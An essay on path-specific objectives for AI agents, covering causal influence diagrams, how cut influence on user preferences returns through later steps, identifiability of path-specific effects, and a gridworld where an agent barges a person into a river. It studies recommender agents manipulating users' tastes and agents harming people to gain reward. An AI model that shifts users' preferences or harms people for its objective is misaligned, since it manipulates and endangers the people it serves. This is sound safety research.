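# How influence cut from an AI system's objective returns over time and through other agents

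## Influence paths, incentives and what it means to cut a path

A path-specific objective scores an AI agent's actions by counting some of their effects and leaving out others. Designers can use one when an agent could do better at its task by influencing something sensitive, such as a person's preferences, and they want it to gain nothing by doing so. The method relies on a causal model, a graph in which arrows show how one variable affects another. Designers cut a path by removing it from the model they use to evaluate the agent's actions. The path still exists in the real world, where the actions have the same effects as before.

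The usual example is a content recommender trained to get clicks. It can raise its score by finding posts that a user already likes. It can also show posts that make the user's tastes more predictable and then cater to those tastes, since predictable users are easier to get clicks from. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from this problem in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They point out that a better reward function is hard to write here because someone would have to specify which preferences users ought to have.

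A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, an essay by Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, describes a version small enough to work by hand. The recommender chooses five posts and suggests them one at a time, and each time the user either clicks or leaves the site. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. The probability for a panda post is only 0.4, but a user who clicks on one comes to like pandas and then clicks on every further panda post. Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 clicks on average, or about 0.97. Five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2. A recommender that maximizes clicks will therefore show pandas, but only because doing so changes the user's opinion. If the user's opinion stayed the same, five panda posts would get about 0.66 clicks, fewer than the cat posts.

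### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph without cycles whose nodes are decisions, utilities or ordinary variables (also called chance nodes or structure nodes). The agent chooses the value of a decision node, trying to make the sum of the utility nodes as large as possible on average. An arrow from X to Y means that Y depends directly on X, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it chooses.

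In the recommender's diagram, the choice of posts is the decision, the number of clicks is the utility, and the user's opinion is an ordinary variable. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because a post can attract clicks without changing the user's opinion. A longer path runs from posts to opinion to clicks.

The graph records only which variables depend on which. To calculate with it, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) combines it with a structural causal model. In this model, every variable except the decision is a function of its parents in the graph and its own random term. The agent's policy is the function for the decision. Once the policy is specified, one can calculate what would happen if a variable took a different value. In a nested counterfactual, a variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while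 the actual decision stays the same. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the example of a site that can show political or apolitical posts. The nested counterfactual there is the number of clicks from a user who sees the posts the site actually chose but holds the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced.

The figure of 0.66 clicks above is the same type of quantity, because it combines panda posts with the opinions of someone who has been reading about cats.

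### When an agent has an incentive to control a variable

An agent can benefit from a change it cannot cause. A chess program would benefit if its opponent resigned at once, so under an earlier definition of incentives, every chess program had an incentive over its opponent's resignation. Carey and colleagues wanted to count only the variables that an agent can both affect and benefit from affecting.

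Their definition works as follows. Take an agent with an optimal policy $\pi^*$, in a situation $\mathrm{pa}_D$ that it may actually meet. Leave its decision as it is, but give X the value that X would have had under some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, some such situation and some such d make a difference to expected utility:

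$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same idea in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy acts on the world only through X, and the other acts through everything else. The incentive exists if the copy that acts through X affects utility. It does in the panda example, where the optimal sequence earns 2 clicks, but the same sequence earns 0.66 when the opinion takes the value it would have had under cat posts.

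Nobody needs the numbers to see that such an incentive is possible. Carey and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. "Admits" means that at least one choice of functions and probabilities on that graph produces the incentive. If the path is missing, no choice of numbers can produce it, and the designers can rule the incentive out by looking at the drawing. If the path is present, the incentive may still fail to appear, for instance because the effect on utility happens to be zero. (The 2020 paper's term was "control incentive". Its authors later added "instrumental", to mark the difference from control that occurs as a side effect.)

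The definition and the theorem cover only diagrams with one decision. The panda recommender qualifies because it chooses all the posts in advance. A recommender that picked each post after seeing how the user reacted to the last one would make five decisions, so the theorem as stated would not apply to it.

### Delicate state, robust state and stability

Only some variables on such a path are a cause for concern. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate only if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily turn out badly.

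Subtlety has several sources. There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, as with political opinions, or the designers may not trust themselves to write down a ranking that does exist. The law may forbid deliberate influence, such as on the market price of an asset. The designers may be able to state the right reward but not enforce it. If the delicate thing is the mechanism that computes the reward, an agent that tampers with it can also remove the penalty for tampering. Finally, an organisation may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law regardless of the political consequences.

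Z denotes the delicate state, and S denotes the robust state, which is the rest of the world's state. The agent may use S as a means to its objective. In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as robust, assuming that a recommender may properly win loyalty by serving people well.

Leaving Z out of the reward function, though simpler, does not remove the incentive to influence Z. If the reward is based only on clicks, the agent still gains by changing opinions as long as opinions affect clicks.

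Removing the incentive to change Z protects Z only if it is also stable, meaning that an agent without that incentive is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or hammers nails with it. They also compare it to a computer system that requires people to type out a full command before it deletes their files, which protects against accidents but not against an intruder who means to delete the files. Path-specific objectives suit cases where accidents are unlikely to do damage but deliberate action could do a great deal.

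Whether a given state is stable is an empirical question and a matter of degree. One harmful example shows that a state is unstable, but there is no general method for proving that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures from many sides. They add that this would fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, also happened to be radicalizing. A recommender whose objective doesn't involve the user's politics would then radicalize the user just by recommending what interests them most.

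### Effects along chosen paths

The idea of counting an effect along some paths and not others is older than its use in AI. Pearl developed it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) for questions like this one. A drug treats a disease but gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also alters the course of the disease. The manufacturer is considering reformulating the drug to eliminate the headaches and needs to know whether it would still work.

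A trial that gave every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer the question, because people also take aspirin for headaches that have nothing to do with the drug. Pearl's solution is to suppose that each patient receives the drug but takes as much aspirin as he or she would have taken without it. With x for treatment, x* for no treatment, Y for recovery and Z for aspirin (in this example only), the natural direct effect is

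$$\mathbb{E}(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*})$$

Pearl then extended this to any set of paths. The analyst chooses the arrows along which the effect may travel. In each variable's function, inputs along the chosen arrows take their new values, while inputs along the other arrows keep the values they would have had under x*. The path-specific effect is the total effect of x on Y in the model with these altered functions.

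The construction switches off arrows but lets the variables change. Suppose that x affects z, that z affects both w and y, and that w also affects y. To isolate the effect that travels from x to z to w to y, we let w respond to the new value of z while the direct arrow from z to y carries the old value. The calculation therefore uses two values of z at once. This is mathematically valid, but no real system could be in that state, which makes these effects hard to measure.

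### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned Pearl's measure of an effect into something for an agent to maximize. They work with an environment that runs over several steps. At each step t there is a delicate state, a robust state, an action and a reward, and each variable depends only on the most recent step. Scoring an action at step t requires the following:

- a candidate action a, which is the one to be scored;
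- a default action ā, with which to compare it;
- a subgraph G′ of the diagram, containing the paths that count. It omits every arrow into the delicate state from actions and from the robust state, from step t onwards;
- a policy π for the agent's later actions, which is the policy the agent currently expects to follow. With later actions settled in this way, only one decision remains open and the graphical test applies.

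The objective is the path-specific effect of a on total utility, relative to ā, along the paths in G′. Farquhar and colleagues show that, apart from a constant that is the same for every candidate, it comes to

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon)$$

Here ε stands for the random terms. We first compute how the delicate state would develop if the agent took the default action. We then compute the utility if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards, with the delicate state still developing as it would under the default. The constant is the expected utility of the default action, and it doesn't affect which action scores highest because it does not vary with a.

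The modified model has no directed path from the action to Z, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z. In this model the delicate state is the same whichever candidate is being scored, so the agent neither gains nor loses anything by changing it.

If the default for the panda recommender is the sequence of cat posts, cats score 0.97 and pandas 0.66, so the recommender shows cats. If the default is the panda sequence, the objective uses the opinions that panda posts would have produced, pandas score 2, and the recommender shows pandas. The cut is equally complete in both cases, and the agent gains nothing by altering opinions in either, but a bad default treats the altered opinions as given. Designers can take the default from the behaviour of a policy they trust, from a rule for how the delicate state tends to evolve, or from that state's present value.

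Several earlier proposals are versions of the same construction. One scores a recommender against a frozen model of the user's preferences, which amounts to holding Z at its present value. Another protects a reward function from tampering by using its current version to judge future states.

The calculation has two practical difficulties. First, the estimate of the delicate state must not depend on anything downstream of the action under evaluation, because that would restore the path. Second, experiments can identify the quantity only for effects over a single step. Farquhar and colleagues can compute it in simulation, where the designers know the functions, but elsewhere one has to approximate it or make further assumptions.

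Gorman's essay shows what can go wrong when an agent has to learn the functions from data. A mobile game matches new players with opponents, and it earns more if a player buys an expensive mace instead of a sword that is just as good. A player who loses to an opponent with a mace comes away overrating maces, and the designers have cut this influence from the agent's objective. The player also gains some skill with a mace, which the designers have left alone. In the data the two changes always occur together, but the objective depends on what a player with the new skill and the old opinion of maces would buy, and there are no such players. If the agent learns a model in which the inflated opinion causes the purchases, the cut works as intended. A model in which the skill causes them fits the data equally well, and with that model the agent goes on promoting maces as though there were no cut.

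More data may help only a little. The rare player who shows the missing combination might be an artist who ignores weapon strength and buys the mace for its looks, and the agent would then base its treatment of every player on that artist's behaviour. This objection does not affect the definition, which assumes the true functions are given. But it is a strong reason not to assume that a system trained on logs of user behaviour has no incentive over Z merely because its designers drew the right diagram.

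### Removing an incentive, removing an influence, holding a variable constant

The path-specific objective removes an incentive. It is easy to credit it with more than that.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. On their definition, he therefore intends to get the money but does not intend to destroy the car. They prove that intention in this sense has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. The car does not meet this criterion because the graph has an arrow from the fire to the car but none from the car to Bob's utility.

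After a cut, the agent has no use for the delicate state but may still damage it, as with Alice's car. Similarly, if every post available to the panda recommender changes people's minds about something, the recommender will change people's minds however it computes its choice. In the comments on Gorman's essay, researchers behind the incentives work agreed that the lack of a control incentive on a variable does not protect it from the agent's influence. Armstrong, Gorman's co-author, thought the danger was greater, since an agent may learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Carey's thesis later introduced a separate term, impact incentive, for an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence serves its utility or is a side effect.

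A designer who wants less influence can subtract an impact penalty from the agent's objective, a term that grows as the agent moves the world away from a baseline. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that an agent with an impact penalty tries not to influence the user's preferences, while an agent with a path-specific objective does not try to influence them. The penalty brings back an incentive to influence preferences, because the agent gains by keeping them near the baseline. It might work to stop a user from developing a new interest. The path-specific objective doesn't create this incentive, but it also doesn't prevent echo chambers and similar feedback loops, which can form without anyone aiming at them.

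The objective also allows the delicate state to change. The calculation uses the values Z would have taken under the default, which may themselves vary a good deal, while the actual Z still depends on the agent's real action and everything else that affects it. Similarly, in Pearl's drug example, patients who take a drug reformulated to cause no headaches can still get headaches from other causes. A recommender with a path-specific objective is likewise free to respond to changes that it finds. If it can observe that a user has become fond of pandas after a trip to the zoo, it will suggest posts about pandas.

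### More than one decision, more than one agent

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to extend the single-decision analysis to agents that act repeatedly or alongside other agents. An analyst can assume that every decision except one follows a fixed policy, or treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision. The second approach works only when there is one agent, and it no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. The path-specific objective uses the first approach, since it assigns the policy π to the agent's later actions before it scores the current one.

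Policies can change during training. In a common setup, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and the diagram has no path from the action through the state of the environment to that score, so by the one-decision test the actor has no incentive to control the state. In practice it behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to predict the reward that the state produces and adjusts its scores to match.

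A deployed recommender also learns, and it serves the same user repeatedly, so its earlier choices may have changed the preferences it now responds to. Other systems may serve that user too, and their designers may not have cut any influence paths. What happens to a cut made for one decision when the agent acts many times or alongside other agents?

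## How influence cut at one step returns through the state at later steps

When a system runs for several steps, an action can change the delicate state indirectly. A recommender's posts may change a user's tastes as soon as the user reads them. They may also bring the user back to the site more often, and the extra time there may change those tastes a week later. If the designers remove only the direct arrow from posts to tastes, the objective still rewards the slower influence.

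### The diagram drawn out over time

The slower influence is visible only when the diagram has a separate copy of each variable for every step. Researchers call drawing these copies unrolling the diagram. In Farquhar and colleagues' environment, the agent observes $S_t$ and $Z_t$ before it chooses the action $A_t$, and $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$ each depend on all three.

Let $A_0$ be the posts that a recommender shows today and $A_1$ the posts it shows tomorrow. $S_1$ is the user's loyalty to the service tomorrow, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the user's tastes tomorrow and the day after. Today's posts can influence tastes along three routes:

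- $A_0 \to Z_1$. The posts change the user's tastes directly, and the change carries over into $Z_2$.
- $A_0 \to S_1 \to Z_2$. The posts make the user more loyal. Loyal users spend longer on the site, and the time they spend there changes their tastes.
- $A_0 \to S_1 \to A_1 \to Z_2$. Tomorrow the recommender observes that the user has become loyal and shows different posts in response, and those posts change the user's tastes.

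The route through $A_1$ counts even though it includes a decision the agent has not yet made, because the policy assigned to later actions makes tomorrow's posts an ordinary variable that depends on loyalty in a known way.

### A worked example

The size of each route is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration. The recommender can show its usual posts ($a_0 = 0$, the default) or a new kind ($a_0 = 1$), and

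$$S_1 = a_0, \quad Z_1 = 0.5a_0, \quad A_1 = S_1, \quad Z_2 = Z_1 + 0.4S_1 + 0.3A_1, \quad \text{reward} = S_1 + 2Z_2$$

With the usual posts, every variable and the reward are 0. With the new posts, loyalty is 1, and tastes move to 0.5 tomorrow and to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 the day after. The reward is then 1 + 2.4 = 3.4.

To remove an arrow, we replace the input that it carries with the value it would have had under the default, which here is 0:

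| Arrows removed | $Z_2$ used in the evaluation | Value of the new posts | $Z_2$ in the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| $A_0 \to Z_1$ | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| $A_0 \to Z_1$ and $S_1 \to Z_2$ | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| $A_0 \to Z_1$, $S_1 \to Z_2$ and $A_1 \to Z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

After all three cuts, all the remaining value comes from loyalty. If the designers cut only the direct arrow, 1.4 of the remaining 2.4 still comes from changing the user's tastes.

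That difference can change what the agent does. Suppose the new posts cost 2 to produce. An agent with only the direct cut values them at 2.4, so it shows them, even though the loyalty they earn is worth only 1. An agent with all three cuts values them at 1, so it keeps showing the usual posts.

If showing the new posts has no downside, the agent with all three cuts also shows them, for the sake of the loyalty. The user's tastes then move to 1.2, as they would have with no cuts. The agent's later decisions start from those changed tastes, and it can exploit them.

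### Which arrows have to go

Because of these three routes, the path-specific objective has to remove the arrows into the delicate state from actions and from the robust state, at the present step and every later one ($A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$ and $S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$ for all $t' \geq t$).

Cutting only the arrows at the present step would not be enough. In the example, it would protect $Z_1$ but leave both routes into $Z_2$ open, so the new posts would still be worth 2.4. In a longer episode, loyalty gained today can last for many days and influence tastes on any of them.

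A change in the robust state can pass to the next step directly or through the agent's response, so the number of routes that first reach the delicate state at a given step doubles with each step. In total, there are three routes by step 2, seven by step 3 and 1,023 by step 10. Each route has to enter the delicate state through an arrow from an action or from the robust state, so removing those two arrows at each of the ten steps, twenty in all, closes every route.

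Farquhar and colleagues' rule also removes the arrow from the present robust state $S_t$ into $Z_{t+1}$, but this makes no difference. $S_t$ is already settled when the agent chooses $A_t$, so it has the same value under the candidate action as under the default.

All the arrows out of the delicate state stay, but in the evaluation they transmit the values that tastes would have had under the default.

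Designers can reopen a route by accident when they forecast those values. Suppose they predict tastes from loyalty, and their program uses the loyalty that the new posts would produce instead of what the usual posts would produce. In the example, the evaluation then uses $Z_2 = 0.4$, and the value of the new posts rises from 1 to 1.8. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues compute the forecast for every future step from the state at the moment of decision, $s_t$ and $z_t$, which the action cannot affect.

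If the agent observes only part of the delicate state, the designers have to cut the paths into both the observed and unobserved parts. The agent can then no longer compute its own objective, because it lacks the values of the unobserved part, but designers who know those values can compute it for the agent.

### The recanting witness

After removing the right arrows, the designers still need to know how much each action is worth in the altered model. In the worked example this is simple arithmetic, because the equations are given. With real users, the designers would have to learn it from data, and some path-specific effects can't be determined even from a complete set of experiments.

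Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which effects these are. They call an effect identifiable from experiments if the results of all possible experiments on the system determine its value. The effect of X on Y along the remaining paths is not identifiable if there is a variable W, other than X, with

- an uncut path from X to W,
- an uncut path from W to Y, and
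- a cut path from W to Y.

If no such W exists, the effect is identifiable, provided that no two variables in the diagram share a hidden cause. If W does exist, calculating the effect requires W to have one value along the uncut path to Y and another along the cut path. Avin and colleagues therefore call W a recanting witness, after a witness who changes his story.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this criterion with an extra "no", writing that an effect is unidentifiable if there is *no* such variable. This appears to be a slip, since their example and conclusion both fit the original version.

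Their example is $S_1$, which meets all three conditions. The arrow from today's posts to loyalty is uncut. Loyalty adds to the reward directly, along another uncut arrow. It also affects the reward through tastes, and the designers have cut that path. The evaluation must therefore use the user's loyalty after seeing the new posts to calculate the direct reward, and the same user's loyalty after seeing the usual posts to work out the tastes. In the general diagram, tomorrow's posts are also a recanting witness, because they affect both later loyalty and later tastes.

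Avin and colleagues use AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS, to illustrate the problem. In their diagram, it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the same antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness because it affects survival directly as well as through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered because, in this diagram, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

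Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can fail to settle such a question by constructing two models that give the same results in every experiment but have different path-specific effects. The variables are abstract, but they could describe a site that can show posts of type 0 or type 1. In both models, two-thirds of users come back the next day after seeing type 0, and one-third after seeing type 1.

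In one model, a third of users return only after seeing a type 1 post, and the other two-thirds return only after seeing a type 0 post. In the other model, a third always return, a third never return, and a third return only after type 0. Experimenters can show each user only one type on a given day, so under either model they would find that a third of users return after type 1 and two-thirds return after type 0.

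Suppose a user's return affects an outcome along two paths, one of which is cut. The outcome is certain if either path carries a return, and otherwise has a probability of 1/2. The uncut path uses the user's response to type 1, and the cut path uses the response to type 0. In the first model, every user returns for one type or the other, so the outcome is certain. In the second, a third of users return for neither, so the probability is 5/6. An agent comparing type 1 with another action worth 0.9 should therefore choose type 1 in the first model and the other action in the second, but its designers cannot determine by experiment which model is correct.

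### What experiments can identify

Avin and colleagues also proved that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which all the cut arrows start at X. For the recommender, X is today's posts, and $A_0 \to Z_1$ is the arrow from those posts into the delicate state.

Experiments can identify the objective that cuts only $A_0 \to Z_1$, but that objective still rewards the agent for changing tastes through loyalty and through tomorrow's posts. To remove those rewards, designers must also cut arrows that start at $S_1$ and $A_1$, and they generally cannot measure what is left after doing so. This conflict does not arise in a single-step episode, where only the direct arrow needs cutting. Farquhar and colleagues exempt one-step effects for this reason.

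Linear models are an exception, as Avin and colleagues point out. The worked example is linear, so its designers could measure the strength of each arrow in a separate experiment, multiply the strengths along each route, and add the results for the routes they had not cut. This would give the correct value of 1 even though $S_1$ is a recanting witness. But the method works only if the effects of the routes add up. If loyal users clicked more only when their tastes had also changed, the designers would need to know which users were loyal and also had changed tastes, and they could not learn this from the separate measurements.

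### What a simulator can do that an experiment cannot

A cross-world quantity combines what would happen to the same person under two different actions. Shpitser (2012), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding*, explains that no experiment can realize one unless it can return the person to their state before the first treatment. Doctors can sometimes come close by waiting for a drug to leave the body, but a site probably could not do the same with a user's opinions.

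Statisticians usually get around this with an assumption. Let M be a mediator, which is a variable on a path between the treatment and the outcome. Y(1, m) is the outcome with treatment if the mediator is set to m, and M(0) is the value that the mediator would take without treatment. The assumption is that these two are independent. In Pearl's drug example, it means that the amount of aspirin a patient would take without the drug tells us nothing about how well that patient would do with the drug and a fixed dose of aspirin. One can then combine the results of two ordinary experiments:

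$$p(Y(1, M(0))) = \sum_m p(Y(1,m)) \, p(M(0)=m)$$

No data can test the assumption, because nobody observes both quantities in the same patient.

When there is a recanting witness, even this assumption is not enough. It concerns two different variables, such as aspirin and recovery, but the recommender's designers need to know how a user's loyalty after the new posts is related to the same user's loyalty after the usual posts. These are two versions of the same variable, and the two models above differ in how they relate them.

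In a simulator, the designers can compute the quantity directly, because they can restore the starting state and run the episode again with the same random numbers. The first run uses the default action and supplies the delicate state for the second, which uses the candidate action. No experiment on people can do this. But the simulator gives the right answer only for simulated users. Its designers had to decide how a user's reactions to different posts are related, and no experimental data could have determined this. Two simulators, one built on each of the two models above, would both match every experiment but give different values for the same action.

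Farquhar and colleagues' own procedure differs slightly. They forecast the delicate state under a trusted policy by drawing it from its probability distribution, so the draw need not share its random numbers with the run that evaluates the candidate action. This resembles what statisticians call an interventional effect, in which a random draw replaces the value that the particular person would have had. Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, note that an interventional effect through a mediator can be nonzero even when the mediator carries no effect for any individual.

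An inaccurate estimate does not bring back the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues argue that all their approximations remove it, because none of the resulting models contains a directed path from the action to the delicate state. The error affects how the agent weighs the effects it may pursue. The agent might show worse posts than it should, but it would not gain by changing the user's tastes.

### Repeated treatments and mediators in medicine

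Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a treatment lasts for months and its effects build on one another. They have found several effects they can estimate in such cases, but most of these include some of the causal paths that designers of a path-specific objective would want to exclude.

The simplest studies have one treatment decision at the start. Miles, Shpitser and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy*, studied HIV patients in Nigeria who had started on different drug regimens. They asked how much of the difference in treatment failure was due to adherence, measured by how regularly patients collected their pills. Toxicity is a recanting witness here because it can lead patients to skip doses and can also stop the body from processing the drug properly.

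Miles and colleagues estimate the regimen's effect on treatment failure through adherence in the second six months, leaving out any influence through toxicity or adherence in the first six months. Their method allows toxicity and treatment failure to share hidden causes, but it assumes that those causes affect neither the choice of regimen nor later adherence. They add that even if researchers measured adherence more often, they could identify only the paths that run straight from the regimen to adherence at one of those times and then on to the outcome.

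Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, make a similar distinction for mediators measured repeatedly after a single exposure. They apply their method to British data on whether a family's socio-economic status affects a child's mental health through the mother's psychological distress. A path counts as mediated if socio-economic status acts directly on the mother's distress at some point. If socio-economic status first changes another time-varying characteristic, which then affects her distress, the path counts as part of the remaining effect.

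Mittinty and Vansteelandt say that researchers could not identify the combined effect of all the paths through the mediator without overly strict assumptions. The identification result behind their narrower effect also requires assumptions, namely independent random terms and no unmeasured common causes of the exposure, the mediators and the outcome.

If we treat tastes as the mediator and today's posts as the only exposure, this division assigns tastes only the direct route from the posts. The remaining effect in the worked example is 2.4, the same as when the designers cut only $A_0 \to Z_1$. The division is a sensible way to understand an effect, but using it to set the objective would leave the agent with a reason to change tastes through loyalty.

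Other methods allow the treatment itself to recur. Shpitser considers HIV patients who take medication month after month. He counts only "proper causal paths", his term for paths that run from a treatment to the outcome without passing through another treatment. If a path runs from the first month's medication through the second month's, he attributes that part of the effect to the second month.

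This definition suits a doctor comparing two fixed schedules, but it fits an agent less well because the agent chooses its later actions in response to the effects of its earlier ones. The route from today's posts through loyalty to tomorrow's posts is not a proper path, so it does not count as an effect of today's posts.

Ou and colleagues extend this approach to studies in which different numbers and types of variables follow each treatment. They assign a treatment history to each variable. In the recommender example, loyalty and the reward could have the history with new posts on both days, while tastes have the history with the usual posts. Each variable may have only one history. This condition, called edge consistency, rules out recanting witnesses.

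As a result, the level of loyalty that affects tastes has to be the same as the level that affects the reward. In the worked example, the calculation removes the direct effects of both days' posts on tastes but keeps the effect of loyalty on tastes. $Z_2$ is therefore 0.4, and the new posts are worth 1.8. This method comes closer to the full cut than one that treats only today's posts as a treatment, but 0.8 of the 1.8 still comes from changing tastes.

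Besides edge consistency, Ou and colleagues assume that the relevant treatment histories have some chance of occurring among people of every background. They also assume that the random terms are independent, which implies the cross-world assumptions. No one can test the cross-world assumptions, so Ou and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher specifies how strongly these assumptions might fail and sees how far the estimate moves. So far the analysis covers discrete variables and only one treatment history besides the one assigned to the outcome.

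Estimates can also depend heavily on the statistical model. Ou and colleagues applied their method to 2,850 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease, to estimate how sustained smoking affects blood pressure through body mass index. Simple regression models gave a reduction in systolic pressure of 1.82 mm Hg, while a combination of machine-learning methods gave a reduction of 0.65 mm Hg. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, but the first estimate is almost three times the second. The participants were also a selected group, since the analysis left out anyone who had died or dropped out before the final examination. A recommender's logs would contain much more data, but its designers would have to model many more steps.

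### Substitutes for the missing effect

Some researchers replace the unidentifiable effect with a similar one that they can estimate. A recent proposal replaces the recanting witness with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the witness's distribution that is used instead of the person's own value along one of the two paths. The effect of a path is then zero whenever that path carries no effect for anyone, which is not true of all interventional effects.

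*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this substitute equals the original effects if the outcome is linear and the witness and the mediator do not interact. The worked example meets both conditions, so a recanting twin would give the correct value there.

In simulations with interactions, the two often disagreed. When all the variables were continuous, the substitute ranked the paths' importance differently in 37.5% of the settings. It gave the wrong sign to the path through the witness alone in 8.1% of settings, and to the path through both the witness and the mediator in 18.8%. When the witness and the outcome were binary, the rankings differed in 56.2% of settings, and the signs of these two paths were wrong in 24.1% and 36.7%, respectively.

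Sign errors are the bigger worry for an agent that compares each action with a default, because they could make a worse action look better. Le and colleagues found that disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's value with the treatment and its value without it. No experiment can measure that correlation, so designers could not easily check whether the substitute was safe in their own case. The simulation settings did not come from any real application, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such errors would occur in practice.

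*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) changes the question so that future trials could answer it. It divides a treatment into parts that researchers could give separately, as with the reformulated drug in Pearl's example. Under the usual structural model, this approach and the one based on nested counterfactuals are closely linked unless there is a recanting witness. This exception matters for the recommender because a site might be able to remove $A_0 \to Z_1$ by designing posts that earn loyalty without directly changing tastes, but no redesign of today's posts could stop that loyalty from changing tastes later.

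Two other papers from 2026 deal with unmeasured causes. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether prenatal care prevents premature births by reducing pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Earlier analyses found that care increased the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia, possibly because care also leads some women to stop smoking, and withdrawal might make pre-eclampsia worse.

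Bai and colleagues leave out the paths through smoking and use measured variables as proxies for hidden causes such as exposure to violence or racism. Their method covers a single treatment decision and still needs a cross-world assumption, which now has to hold among people with the same hidden causes. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) addresses the case where the witness itself is unmeasured.

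*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) keeps the original effect and uses additional information to identify it. Under certain conditions, a cross-world effect can be written as a weighted average of effects that each involve only one world. The weights come from a pre-treatment marker of each person's susceptibility. For the site with two types of post, a suitable marker might separate users who always return, users who never return, and users who return for only one type. The two models imply different numbers of users in each group, so a site that could observe such a marker could tell the models apart.

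## The agent's own later decisions

A path-specific objective covers a single decision. At its next decision, the agent gets a new objective, which starts from the state of the world at that moment. The delicate state may have changed by then, perhaps through the agent's own actions, and the agent can take advantage of the change.

### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues built a small environment in which this happens. An agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, the ice cream melts before it arrives. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river, and the agent can push them into the water. The person's position is the delicate state.

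| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person lands in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges, takes the short way and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues compute an oracle return, which subtracts 11 for barging, to judge that behaviour. The standard agent's oracle return is 10 − 11 = −1. In this environment, unlike most with a delicate state, the designers could add that penalty to the reward.

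The path-specific agent evaluates its actions with the person's position fixed at its current value. While the person is on the path, the short way earns nothing in this evaluation, even after a push. The agent therefore takes the long path and scores 1 on both measures.

The listed payoffs include no penalty for delay, and this leaves a tie. In the evaluation, the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so barging first and then taking the long path scores 1, the same as taking the long path straight away. An agent that broke the tie by barging would then find the person in the river and take the short way for 10. A small discount on later rewards is enough to prevent this, but the discount is then the agent's only reason not to barge, because the push itself doesn't affect the score.

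Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. At the next decision, it sees the person in the river, holds that position fixed, and deliberately takes the short way.

| Agent | Average return | Average oracle return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

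Both figures in the last row are consistent with an accidental push in just under 5% of episodes, because each push raises the return from 1 to 10 and lowers the oracle return from 1 to −1.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that in many cases we want an agent to adapt like this. Once the person is in the water, taking the long path doesn't get them out and only melts the ice cream as well, which lowers the oracle return from −1 to −10. With the same accident rate, an agent that always took the long path would have an average oracle return of about 0.47, roughly half the adaptive agent's. The agent would also switch to the short path if the person had slipped and fallen in, and few people would object to that.

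### Accidents add up

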